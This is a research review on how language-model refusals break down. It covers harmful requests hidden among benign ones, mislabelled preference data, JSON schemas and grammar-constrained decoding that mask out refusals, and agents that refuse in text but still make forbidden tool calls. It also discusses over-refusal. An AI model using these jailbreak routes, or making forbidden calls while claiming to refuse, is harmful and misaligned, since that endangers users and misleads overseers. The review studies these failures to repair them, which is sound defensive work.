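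*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) offers some evidence against another possible explanation, that extra tasks make a model less likely to follow rules in general. Three models followed formatting rules 2% to 21% less often when they also had to solve a problem, but they followed rules about what to avoid almost as often as without the problem. This evidence is only suggestive, because refusing is trained into a model and these rules were in the prompt.

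### Retraining as a test of the cause

Kim and colleagues tried two ways of training Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-14B on batches of questions. One showed the models good responses, which might be enough if batches were merely unfamiliar. The other directly strengthened their preference for the safe response, which would be necessary if that preference was weak. They used 500 training examples, each a batch with one harmful question.

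One version was trained to imitate the ideal response through supervised fine-tuning, the same method as ordinary instruction training. The other was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. None of the harmful questions used in training appeared in the tests.

| Model and test questions | Before | After imitating ideal responses | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
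| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 41.3% | 23.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrongREJECT | 49.2% | 29.8% | 0.6% |
| Phi-4-14B, JailbreakBench | 28.3% | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-14B, StrongREJECT | 34.5% | 9.9% | 0.3% |

The starting rates are lower than in the main test because each is an average over several positions of the harmful question.

DPO worked almost completely, and its effect carried over to batches larger than those in training and to other kinds of harmless questions. The models also did not learn to reject every batch. Llama's accuracy on batches of math problems rose from 76.4% to 78.7%, while Phi's fell from 94.3% to 92.5%. However, math problems are an easy test of over-refusal because they don't resemble harmful requests. A better test would include harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

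The difference between the two methods does not fully support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the core problem was a weak preference and not lack of exposure. Imitation removed about two fifths of Llama's harmful answers on JailbreakBench and nearly two thirds of Phi's, so exposure evidently helped. DPO also exposed the models to batches, so its success is not evidence against unfamiliarity as a cause.

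DPO could also outperform imitation simply because it focuses training more on the harmful item, whatever originally weakened the refusals. Imitation trains on every token of the ideal response. If that response has 400 tokens and the refusal takes up 20 of them, only 5% of the tokens train the model to refuse. DPO subtracts the log probability of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. When both contain the same answers to the harmless questions, those parts largely cancel, and most of the training signal comes from the harmful item.

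The experiment did not test DPO on the same harmful questions asked alone, which would be a useful comparison. If that training also fixed refusals in the batches, the models would have needed stronger refusals in general. If it did not, safety training would have to include the batch format itself. Either way, the original failure would still count as mismatched generalization. The experiment does show that a few hundred contrasting pairs closed the gap in refusals, while a few hundred good examples did not.

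Kim and colleagues also measured the refusal signal before and after the retraining, on a scale where 0 is the level for a harmless prompt and 1 is the level for a harmful question asked alone. For batches, the signal rose from 0.147 before DPO to 0.404 afward. Harmful answers almost disappeared even though the signal was still less than halfway up the scale. A strong signal at the end of the prompt is apparently not necessary for a refusal, so a weak one can't be the whole explanation for the harmful answers.

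Nobody has reported whether the repair works against an attacker who adapts to it. Kim and colleagues leave that to future work, and they retrained only two of the three open models. On a related problem, *HarDBench* (2026) reports that preference training taught models to decline to complete harmful drafts in joint writing tasks, without making them worse at harmless ones.

### What filters missed

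Kim and colleagues also tested whether three systems that screen incoming prompts would catch the harmful question: Llama Guard 4, OpenAI's moderation service and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. Depending on the system, they flagged 37% to 92% of the harmful questions sent alone, but only 19% to 43% of those in the largest batches. A filter that looks for strange, machine-generated text would do no better, because a list of ordinary questions reads like ordinary text.

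The decline resembles the fading signal in the language models, and a filter that gives one verdict on a whole prompt may well have the same problem. Screening the questions one at a time might avoid it. Llama Guard 4 was also one of the study's three judges, and in that role it was given the original harmful question and the response, without the batch prompt. It agreed with GPT-5.3-Chat 88% of the time, which is a hint that separate screening could work, but the study did not test whether such a filter would stop the attacks.

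### Harmful material inside other tasks, and later models

Harmful text can appear in a list of harmless questions, but a user may also ask a model to translate or summarize it. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tests nine leading models on such tasks using 1,357 pieces of harmful material. Tasks that relied heavily on the supplied text were more likely to go wrong.

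But researchers disagree about what counts as a failure here. That paper holds that a professional translator would refuse to process such material, so a model should too. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) treats translation as a legitimate task even when the text is sensitive, and counts a refusal as an error. A model that translated an alarming sentence could fail the first paper's test and pass the second's. The KAIST study avoids this dispute because its harmful questions ask for harmful help directly.

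Maskey and colleagues also found that the direction for refusing harmful requests inside Llama-3.1-8B was nearly the same across tasks. Suppressing it cut such refusals from 68% to 20%. Mistaken refusals of harmless requests followed directions that varied with the task. If refusals of harmful requests do rely on one shared mechanism, a batch would only need to trigger it, which may be why so little training repaired the failure.

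No independent team seems to have replicated the KAIST result. Kim and colleagues tested the commercial models in April 2026 and reported their findings to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the study does not show whether later versions behave differently. The closest recent evidence comes from agents, which are models that work in several steps and use software tools before answering. Tool results and further instructions surround the user's request to an agent, much as harmless questions surround a harmful one in a batch.

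In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests paired with images. Each model answered once without tools and once with tools for tasks such as zooming in or reading text. With tools, every model's rate of failing to refuse rose on all three sets of requests, and the average rate rose from 32.3% to 38.0%. The effect was far smaller than in the KAIST study, but the researchers kept their prompts neutral, so instructions against refusing did not contribute to it.

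The content of the tool results made little difference. The models failed to refuse 34.2% of the time when a zoom tool secretly returned the original image, and 34.0% when the tool worked. Repeating the user's request just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average. Takehi and colleagues see this as evidence that the request had been diluted, which fits the KAIST finding that the harm signal fades by the end of the prompt. The repetition may also have prompted the models to reconsider. The team also found more failures after more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence because a model that is about to refuse has little need to call a tool.

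In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four newer OpenAI models, both directly and through five software systems built for scientific work. They sent each direct request three times and counted it as a success if any answer was harmful. One of the systems raised the success rate for GPT-5.2 from 2% to 72%. None of the five raised it for the later GPT-6-Luna.

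GPT-6-Luna was less resistant to an automated attacker that rewrote its requests based on the model's earlier responses. The attacker succeeded on 2% of requests when the model ran alone and on 8% to 30% when it ran inside the five systems. So a model that refuses plain requests in a new setting can still be easier to attack there. Some combinations of model and system lowered the rate of harmful answers. Lee and colleagues had not yet determined whether the instructions, the added context, the tools or the repeated calls caused the changes.

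## Preference data that taught a model to comply when given a formatting rule

Kim and colleagues restored refusals in batches with a few hundred preference pairs. Preference pairs can also weaken refusals if they mark a harmful answer as the better response. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri found that this had happened to OLMo 2, an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and traced the failure to particular pairs. They describe the work in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies how language models work internally.

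According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the institute released OLMo 2's full training data, training code and thousands of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Xiao and Aranguri could therefore compare the 7-billion-parameter model just before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). They could also edit the preference pairs and rerun DPO, which Wei and colleagues could not do with closed models.

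### Refusals that disappeared in one training stage

Both checkpoints refused the harmful requests when no distractor was attached. When an ordinary rule about length or style was added, the checkpoint from before DPO still refused, but the later one often complied. For one request to spread false information about a competitor, adding a rule raised the later checkpoint's compliance rate from 0% to 95%.

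The main test used 120 requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each checkpoint answered every request 100 times, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers for harm. The requests all had a very specific format, because Xiao and Aranguri first noticed the behavior in requests like these. But harmful answers also rose sharply on a separate set of more natural prompts, and the effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

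### How the tracing method works

Attribution here means tracing a model's behavior back to its training data. The method represents the change in behavior as one vector and each preference pair as another, then looks for pairs that point the same way as the change. It has four steps:

1. Find prompts that isolate the change. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests. The researchers kept 150 that drew harmful answers only from the later checkpoint, and only with a rule attached.
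2. Compute a vector for the change in behavior. For each of the 150 prompts, run both checkpoints' responses through the earlier checkpoint and average the activations over each response. Then subtract the average for the earlier checkpoint's response from the average for the later one's. The mean of the 150 differences is the behavior vector, **b**, which serves as the probe.
3. Compute a vector for each preference pair. Average the activations over each response in the same way, then subtract the rejected response's average from the preferred one's. The result is **d**.
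4. Rank all the pairs by the cosine similarity between **b** and **d**:

$$\cos(\mathbf{b},\mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{b}|\,|\mathbf{d}|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score.

Suppose activations consisted of two numbers. The first is higher when a response complies with a harmful request, and the second when it follows rules about form. On one prompt, the activations average (5, 4) over the later checkpoint's harmful answer and (1, 1) over the earlier checkpoint's refusal. The behavior vector is the difference, (4, 3), which has length 5.

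| Preference pair | Preferred response | Rejected response | **d** | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, compliance preferred | (4, 5) | (1, 1) | (3, 4) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Harmless request, better-formatted answer preferred | (0, 4) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 6 / (5 × 2) = 0.60 |
| Harmful request, refusal preferred | (1, 1) | (4, 5) | (−3, −4) | −24 / (5 × 5) = −0.96 |

The pair that rewards harmful compliance gets the highest score. The harmless pair also scores fairly high, because the later checkpoint's answer was harmful and also followed the formatting rule, and the behavior vector includes both differences. The numbers in real activations don't have such clear meanings. In OLMo 2's data, the scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.59.

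Xiao and Aranguri checked whether the vector captured the right behavior by adding it to the earlier checkpoint's activations while the checkpoint was answering. The checkpoint then complied with many more of the harmful requests that included a formatting rule, but its responses to those without one hardly changed.

In the top-ranked pairs, the prompt was harmful and often included detailed instructions about tone and format, and the preferred response complied while the rejected one refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the refusal was preferred over the compliant response.

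### Editing the data and retraining

A high similarity score does not prove that a pair caused the behavior. Researchers often test attribution methods by planting bad examples in a dataset because, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out, nobody knows the true causes in real data. Xiao and Aranguri instead edited the real data and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint. They compared the results with those of a model retrained on all 378,000 pairs. For this test they used the 120 requests from real conversations, which had not been used to build the vector.

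| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers | What would remain of a 40% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | 14.8% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | 8.8% |
| Drop all pairs with responses from four of the 20 source models | 84% | 6.4% |

The reductions are relative to the model retrained on unedited data. The 40% in the last column is only an illustration.

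Removing pairs gives the clearest evidence about the cause because it adds nothing to the data. Swapping labels also adds thousands of new examples that reward refusing, which would probably have reduced harmful answers even if the original labels had done no damage. The 30,000 pairs were about 8% of the data, so a small part of the dataset accounted for most of the behavior.

The 84% is harder to interpret. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset. Xiao and Aranguri identified the four whose preferred responses appeared most often among the top-ranked pairs, then dropped every pair that included a response from any of them. Each of the four ranking methods they tried picked a different set of four models, and the 84% apparently comes from the most successful set. This edit also removes much more data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs,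 or some 139,000, would include a response from at least one of the four. That is more than four times as many pairs as in the other two edits.

The edits did little harm to general ability. Removing the top-ranked pairs did not noticeably change scores on tests of school math and instruction following. Swapping their labels slightly lowered the math score, and swapping more pairs lowered it further. Some high-ranking pairs may have been harmless, like the one in the example, and swapping those would reward the worse answer. Both edits slightly increased over-refusal. Dropping the four models made no statistically significant difference to the math score.

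Xiao and Aranguri also compared their vector method with two other ways of ranking the pairs. One used gradients, which show how training on a pair would change the model's parameters. The other used GPT-5-mini to judge how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one. The vector method reduced harmful answers most when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when they removed the fewest pairs. Ranking the full dataset cost about $30 with the vector method, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini.

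### Wrong labels and missing coverage

The earlier OLMo 2 checkpoint refused harmful requests with formatting rules. DPO then weakened those refusals, partly because some preference pairs rewarded compliance. This differs from mismatched generalization, in which the refusals would never have extended to such requests, so it needs a different repair. If a developer only added more refusals in this format, the faulty pairs would still train the model to comply.

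When Xiao and Aranguri grouped OLMo 2's preference pairs by the behaviors they resembled, they found one group in which the preferred responses complied with harmful requests and another in which they refused. This mixture may explain why the model kept refusing plain requests. If the pairs that rewarded compliance often included formatting instructions, the model could have learned to comply mainly when it saw such instructions. Testing this would require removing only the pairs with formatting instructions. One existing result doesn't support the explanation, since removing the pairs that GPT-5-mini ranked highest for instruction following and toxicity together worked no better than removing those it ranked highest for toxicity alone.

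The labels came from an automated process. Several of the 20 models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the preferred response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected response. If the grader gave credit for following instructions, a harmful answer that kept to a word limit could easily have been graded higher than a refusal that ignored it. Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness in reward models, whose preference for safe responses shrank as batches grew.

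Whether a label is wrong also depends on what a developer wants the model to refuse. The five top-ranked pairs include crude comic fiction and a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and some developers would allow at least the poem. Some of the lowest-ranked pairs instead reward what looks like over-refusal. In one, the preferred response declines to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. Removing pairs that reward compliance while keeping pairs like this one could well make a model too cautious, which fits the slight increase in over-refusal.

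Wrong labels may not be the whole cause, since more than a third of the behavior remained after 30,000 pairs were removed. Pairs ranked below those 30,000 may have caused the rest. *Unintentional Unalignment* also showed, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that DPO can weaken refusals even when every label is right.

### A similar problem in Olmo 3's data

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a later Goodfire project, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful lessons in preference data before training on it. They examined Dolci, the preference pairs made for Olmo 3, with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognizable concept.

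The researchers grouped pairs by the features present in either response, ignoring which response was preferred. Within each group, they then checked which features were more common in the preferred responses. If compliance was more common in those responses, they expected DPO to strengthen it. They tested these predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci. The predicted changes in features closely matched the actual ones, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit.

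Some groups contained pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that many of these pairs used a fictional setting to make the request seem acceptable. In OLMo 2's case, the distractor was a formatting rule, so the two datasets had similar labeling problems but not necessarily the same weakness. Goodfire has an interest in favorable results because it is building the method into a product it sells, but Dolci is public, so others can check the pairs.

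Bhalla and colleagues compared four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters before and after DPO. Three used the Dolci dataset, and the largest used an older one, Tulu 3. After DPO, all four refused both harmful and harmless requests less often, and the drop in refusals of harmless requests was an improvement. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) attributes part of the safety loss to the pairs that rewarded harmful compliance.

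The team tried removing the problem pairs and also tried reward shaping, which changes the reward that a response earns in training:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,s(x,y)$$

Here r is the original reward for response y to prompt x, and s measures how strongly the response expresses an unwanted concept, such as harmful compliance. The number λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and an s of 1, while a refusal has a reward of 2 and an s of 0. If λ is 0.5, the harmful answer still has the higher corrected reward, at 2.5 compared with 2. If λ is 2, its corrected reward falls to 1, below the refusal's 2.

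Removing a preference pair only stops the model from learning from it, while a strong enough correction can teach the model the opposite preference. This probably explains why reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Reward shaping also kept much of the general improvement from DPO.

The researchers had more trouble preventing four other unwanted behaviors that appeared only with particular kinds of prompts, including flattery in response to odd physics questions and invented links on sensitive topics. The best method for each reduced the behavior on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable. Another of the four was writing a kind of questionable fan fiction. Olmo 3's earlier instruction data contained a larger group of examples of it, and removing examples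 from the preference data could not undo what the model had already learned from these.

### When filtering fails

In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee found that removing training examples usually does little. They studied seven behaviors that a small version of Olmo 3 showed after instruction training, including bold formatting, political lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked about 25,000 training examples by several attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

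Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid". Removing 10% of the data, chosen to target such wording, did not make it less frequent in the model's answers. Weak attribution methods are unlikely to be the full explanation. In a simpler test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language model rated most suspect cut this rate to zero, while random removal cut it to 13.9%.

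Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples most associated with it did reduce refusals. Training only on coding problems brought out most of the other behaviors but did not increase refusals. When Rosser and Lee added the refusal-related examples back to the coding data, the refusals returned. They suggest that most of the behaviors were already in the model as part of a general assistant style that almost any instruction data could bring out, but that the model had to learn refusal from particular examples.

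This fits the OLMo 2 result, although Xiao and Aranguri removed preference pairs to stop a model from complying, while Rosser and Lee removed instruction examples and made a model refuse less. Together, the experiments suggest that the examples that shape refusals are concentrated enough to find. Rosser and Lee's result also suggests that filtering data for another purpose could weaken a model's refusals, because removing a limited set of examples can be enough. However, their version of Olmo 3 was a rough approximation. They trained it on a 1% sample and updated only a small set of added parameters. It gave usable answers in the role of an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model.

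In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reported a related result from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with responses from another Gemini model, and Gemini 3 Flash picked up the other model's habit of expressing doubt that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts whose responses mentioned dates had almost no effect on the habit, but keeping those prompts and replacing their responses with ones from Olmo's data removed it.

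If a prompt is dropped from the training data, the model may respond to it based on what it has learned from similar examples. A replacement response shows the model what to do instead. Swapping labels in OLMo 2's data may have worked better than removing pairs for the same reason.

The tracing method failed on another behavior in Dolci. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. DPO raised Olmo 3 7B's rate from 12% to 32%. The team ranked the pairs by Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed up to 60,000, twice as many as in the OLMo 2 experiment, but the behavior did not decrease.

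The pairs contained no explicit examples of this behavior. In about half of the dataset, a large model had written every preferred response and a much smaller one every rejected response. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Blank and colleagues conclude that the model learned the tendency from small differences spread across the whole dataset. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when every label was reversed. Reversing every label is impractical because it would also teach the model to prefer the smaller model's weaker answers. Blank and colleagues recommend that developers choose preferred and rejected responses from models that give in to users about equally often.

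The same could apply to refusals. If the models that wrote most of the preferred responses were also more willing to answer harmful requests, some of that willingness might pass to the trained model through pairs that look harmless. This would help explain why dropping four source models worked so well for OLMo 2, though it may also have worked because it removed more data. Removing the same number of pairs at random would help separate these two explanations.

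## Requests for JSON and other structured output

OLMo 2 learned from its preference data to comply when a harmful request came with a formatting rule. Developers often can't avoid such rules, because a program reads the model's answer and needs each piece of information in a fixed place. A developer can ask for a format in the prompt, which the model may ignore, or use software that enforces the format by restricting which tokens the model can write. Refusals can fail with either method, but the causes and fixes differ.

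### Why programs need structured output

A shop's program might need each order as JSON with a customer name, a product code and a whole number of items. If a model replies with an ordinary sentence or leaves out the product code, the program may crash or ship the wrong item.

A schema describes what valid data must look like. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual language for writing schemas, which can specify the type of each value, the length of a list or a pattern that text must match. In the paper's tests, when nothing forced its output to match the schema, a small Llama model followed simple schemas acceptably but did much worse on complex ones.

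OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* describes two ways to enforce an output format. JSON mode ensures only that the output is valid JSON, so an order, for example, could still lack its product code. The stricter feature, also called Structured Outputs, makes the output match the developer's schema.

### When the prompt asks for a format

A model can still refuse in ordinary sentences when its prompt asks for a particular format. But in the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 answered about a third of the harmful requests that came with a rule to respond in JSON. At least three explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

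The model may have learned to refuse by writing a short apology in ordinary sentences. If a format has no room for such sentences, the model has no other practiced way to decline. If so, adding a place for a refusal should restore refusals.

The model may instead prioritize following the format over refusing, a case of competing objectives. If so, an instruction that puts safety first should restore refusals even if the format still has no place for them.

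The third possibility is mismatched generalization, in which the model fails to refuse because harmful requests in this form are unfamiliar to it. If so, a common format should weaken refusals less than an invented one with equally demanding rules, and a format's effect should shrink as developers add refusals in that format to the safety data.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, tested a simple kind of structured output, multiple-choice questions in which every answer was harmful. They wrote 300 questions in Chinese and translated them into English. They then added an option to decline without changing the other answers. In five of the six models that got the extra option, harmful answers fell by more than four fifths. Qwen3-Max's rate, for example, dropped from 66.0% to 1.0%.

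This result supports the first explanation less strongly than it seems to, because the new option also tells the model that declining is allowed, which would weaken any competition between the format and refusing. In another test, they gave GPT-4o a safety instruction without adding the option, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 34.3% to 1.3%, exactly as far as with the option. GPT-4o could therefore refuse even when the format had no place for a refusal, which favors the competition explanation. However, they report this test for only one model.

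Llama-3.1-8B hardly improved with the option to decline, as its rate fell from 70.0% to 64.7%. It chose the option only 2.0% of the time and refused in its own words 33.3% of the time, so the lack of a place to refuse was not its main problem.

Chen and colleagues then trained this model on refusals of harmful multiple-choice questions. At first it also refused harmless multiple-choice questions, apparently because it had learned to refuse the format rather than the harm. They trained the next version on 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless ones with answers. On 60 new harmful questions, harmful answers fell from 65% to zero, though with so few questions the 95% confidence interval for the zero extends to 6%. The model refused none of 60 harmless questions. The unfamiliarity explanation predicts this result, but competition could also explain it, because such training makes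 refusing more likely relative to following the format.

Research on reasoning suggests how a format request may compete with a model's other work. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking for a format made open models worse at math, science, logic and writing. The request itself caused most of the loss, before any software enforced the format. The models recovered most of the loss when they answered freely and converted the answer afterward.

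The loss of accuracy does not seem specific to JSON. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on hard math problems fell by 12.2 percentage points with JSON and 13.2 with XML, another data format, while GPT-4o-mini's fell by 28.0 points with either. Following a format apparently uses some of the model's capacity, which might leave less for recognizing harm. But neither study measured refusals, and declining a request takes far less work than solving a hard math problem. Most recent closed models in *The Format Tax* also lost little or no accuracy, so this effect may matter less for them.

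A better experiment would vary three things separately in an open model: whether the format has a place for a refusal, how demanding the format's rules are, and how many refusals in that format the safety data contains. Researchers would also have to check the preference data for pairs that reward harmful compliance, like those in OLMo 2's.

### When software enforces the format

Constrained decoding works one token at a time. Before each token, the software compares what the model has written so far with the required format and works out which next tokens could still lead to a valid result. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is known as masking. It then renormalizes the remaining probabilities, meaning it scales them up so that they add to 1, and picks a token from them. The process repeats until the output is complete. In symbols:

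$$P_G(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\mathbb{1}[\,y_t \in V_G(y_{<t})\,]}{\sum_{v \in V_G(y_{<t})} P(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the next token and y_{<t} is everything the model has written so far. P is the model's probability and P_G is the probability under format G. V_G(y_{<t}) is the set of tokens that the format allows next. 𝟙 is 1 if y_t is in that set and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the sum of the model's probabilities for all the allowed tokens.

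Suppose a model has just received a harmful request, and its first token settles what kind of response follows. With made-up numbers, the probabilities might be:

| What the first token begins | No enforcement | Format with no place for a refusal | Format that allows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal in words | 0.90 | 0 | 0.918 |
| A harmful answer in the format | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.061 |
| A harmless answer in the format | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.020 |
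| Other text outside the format | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

In the second column of numbers, the format allows only two of the tokens. Their probabilities add up to 0.08, so the probability of the harmful answer becomes 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75. A model that would have refused nine times in ten now never refuses in words. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so one token with zero probability makes the response impossible. Raising the refusal's original probability from 0.90 to 0.9999 would not change this.

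In this example, the refusal fails even though safety training worked as intended. Training made a refusal by far the most likely response, but it did not change the three-to-one balance between harmful and harmless answers in the format, and masking preserves that balance.

The probability of a refusal is zero only when the format has no place for one. Many schemas include a free-text field where a model can decline, but the model may first have to write the label of an ordinary answer, which makes a refusal less likely.

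### Training a model to write harmless code

Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, found that a model trained to refuse only in words may write harmful code when software requires its output to be code. They developed a fix, CodeShield, which teaches the model what to write when it can't refuse in words.

CodeShield uses direct preference optimization (DPO) with three kinds of response to each harmful request, in this order of preference:

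$$\text{refusal in words} \;\succ\; \text{harmless code} \;\succ\; \text{harmful code}$$

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to". The harmless code is unrelated to the request and comes from a public collection of ordinary programs. A refusal should be the most likely response when the model can write freely, and harmless code should be the most likely when the format rules out refusals. In the example above, suppose such training left the probability of a refusal at 0.90 but changed the harmful answer's to 0.002 and the harmless answer's to 0.078. Under the format that rules out refusals, the harmless answer would then have a probability of 0.078 / 0.08, or 0.975.

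The researchers used 2,000 harmful requests and five pieces of harmless code for each. Every piece appeared in two preference pairs, once as the rejected response against a refusal and once as the preferred response against harmful code, for a total of 20,000 pairs. They varied the code because a format could easily exclude a single stock response. They also trained the models on 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve their skills.

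For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on pairs in which the preferred answer was a refusal in words and the rejected answer was harmful code. The table shows the results when software required the models to answer in code, averaged over two sets of harmful requests. The last column gives the share of ordinary programming problems that the models solved on the first try, averaged over two standard tests.

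| Model | Harmful answers, original | After training on refusals in words | After CodeShield | Coding problems solved, before and after CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% | 68.6% → 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% | 49.3% → 51.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% | 53.7% → 46.9% |

Training on refusals in words worked well when the models could write freely, cutting Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate from 28.4% to 5.4%, for example. The same training barely helped that model when software required code. The preference pairs compared harmful code only with refusals, which the required format ruled out, so the model was not taught to prefer harmless code to harmful code.

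The format also accounted for more of the failures in some original models than in others. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 71.9% of the requests even when it could refuse freely, so its refusals were already weak. After CodeShield, it still gave harmful answers to 22.6% of the requests when writing freely, more than under the required format. CodeShield was evidently better at making this model write harmless code instead of harmful code than at making it refuse.

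A language model judged the answers and agreed with human judgments on 87 of 100 sampled responses. Errors of that size could account for the difference between 5.6% and 7.9%, but not for a fall from 83% to 6%. On a stricter measure, which counted only code that would do what the request asked, the three rates fell from 33–55% to 2–3%. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker that revised the format in response to the model's answers, and the rate of harmful answers stayed between about 4% and 13% on each set of requests.

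The effect on ordinary coding varied by model. Llama 3 8B solved about one-eighth fewer problems than before. The drop was slightly larger when it was trained only on refusals in words, so the harmless code probably didn't cause it. Qwen2.5-7B improved, perhaps because of the 40,000 coding tasks.

These coding tests use ordinary programming problems, so they would not reveal a kind of over-refusal that could matter more in practice. Programs for testing a company's own security can look a lot like attacks, and a model might answer a legitimate request for such a program with unrelated code. The user would get no notice that the model had declined, and software that expected working code might run whatever it received. An explicit refusal is safer whenever the interface allows one.

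### A separate place for refusals

A refusal may not fit the developer's schema, so OpenAI's API returns it in a separate field called "refusal". The developer's program checks this field before using the data, and can show the refusal to the user or handle it another way. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* presents the field as a way for the model to keep refusing unsafe requests and for programs to detect those refusals.

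This is the last column in the earlier example, where a refusal keeps a probability of 0.918. The constraint has little effect on refusals there because the format allows them. But allowing refusals only helps if the model is likely to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B almost never picked the option to decline in the multiple-choice test, and adding a field would not have fixed that.

The program that receives the response also has to accept a refusal as a valid response. If it treats every missing answer as an error and keeps resending the request until it gets data, the model has repeated chances to comply.

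Harmless requests can run into a similar problem. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to follow the schema and may invent content if the user's input is unrelated to the schema. For example, a program that extracts orders from emails might turn a birthday greeting into an order that nobody placed. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. Developers can also allow for refusals in their own formats, and Chen and colleagues recommend that systems include valid responses for declining a request or passing it to a person.

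### Whether written refusals carry over to tool calls

When a model uses a tool, it writes a structured message that names a function and supplies its inputs, and software then runs the function. A harmful tool call can therefore move money or open private records before anyone reads the model's reply. Unlike a model forced to reply in code, an agent can usually still refuse in words, but three studies from 2026 found that such a refusal often doesn't stop the call.

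In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models simulated tools in six fields, including finance, education and law. They collected 17,420 results, mostly from requests for forbidden actions, and some of these requests included known jailbreaks. All six models sometimes refused in their text but made the forbidden tool call anyway.

Adding safety instructions raised the share of runs without a forbidden call for every model, by 15 to 42 percentage points. But 219 runs, about 5% of those with the safety instructions, still combined a written refusal with a forbidden call. The researchers looked for the refusal in the final message, after all the calls had finished, so some of these models may have opened private records and then declined to share them. That is less serious than sharing the records, but still a breach.

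Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared matched requests with and without tools on five open models. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call when tools were available, depending on the model. The tool versions also mentioned specific tools, so the different wording, the tools themselves or both could have weakened the refusals.

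Gupta and colleagues also measured the refusal direction in each model's activations. Its signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models. In all five, a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. (This is the chance that a randomly chosen case with an unsafe call has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing.)

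To test whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it to its level in the matching chat request. This prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models. It prevented 90% in the fifth, but almost entirely by stopping the model from calling any tool. At least 80% of the calls that the five models still made were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model calls a tool more than whether the call is safe.

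It is also somewhat unclear what the signal measures. Erasing a true refusal direction should make a model refuse less, but erasing this one made two of the five models refuse more. The fading signal resembles what Kim and colleagues found in batches of questions, but the fading explains less here.

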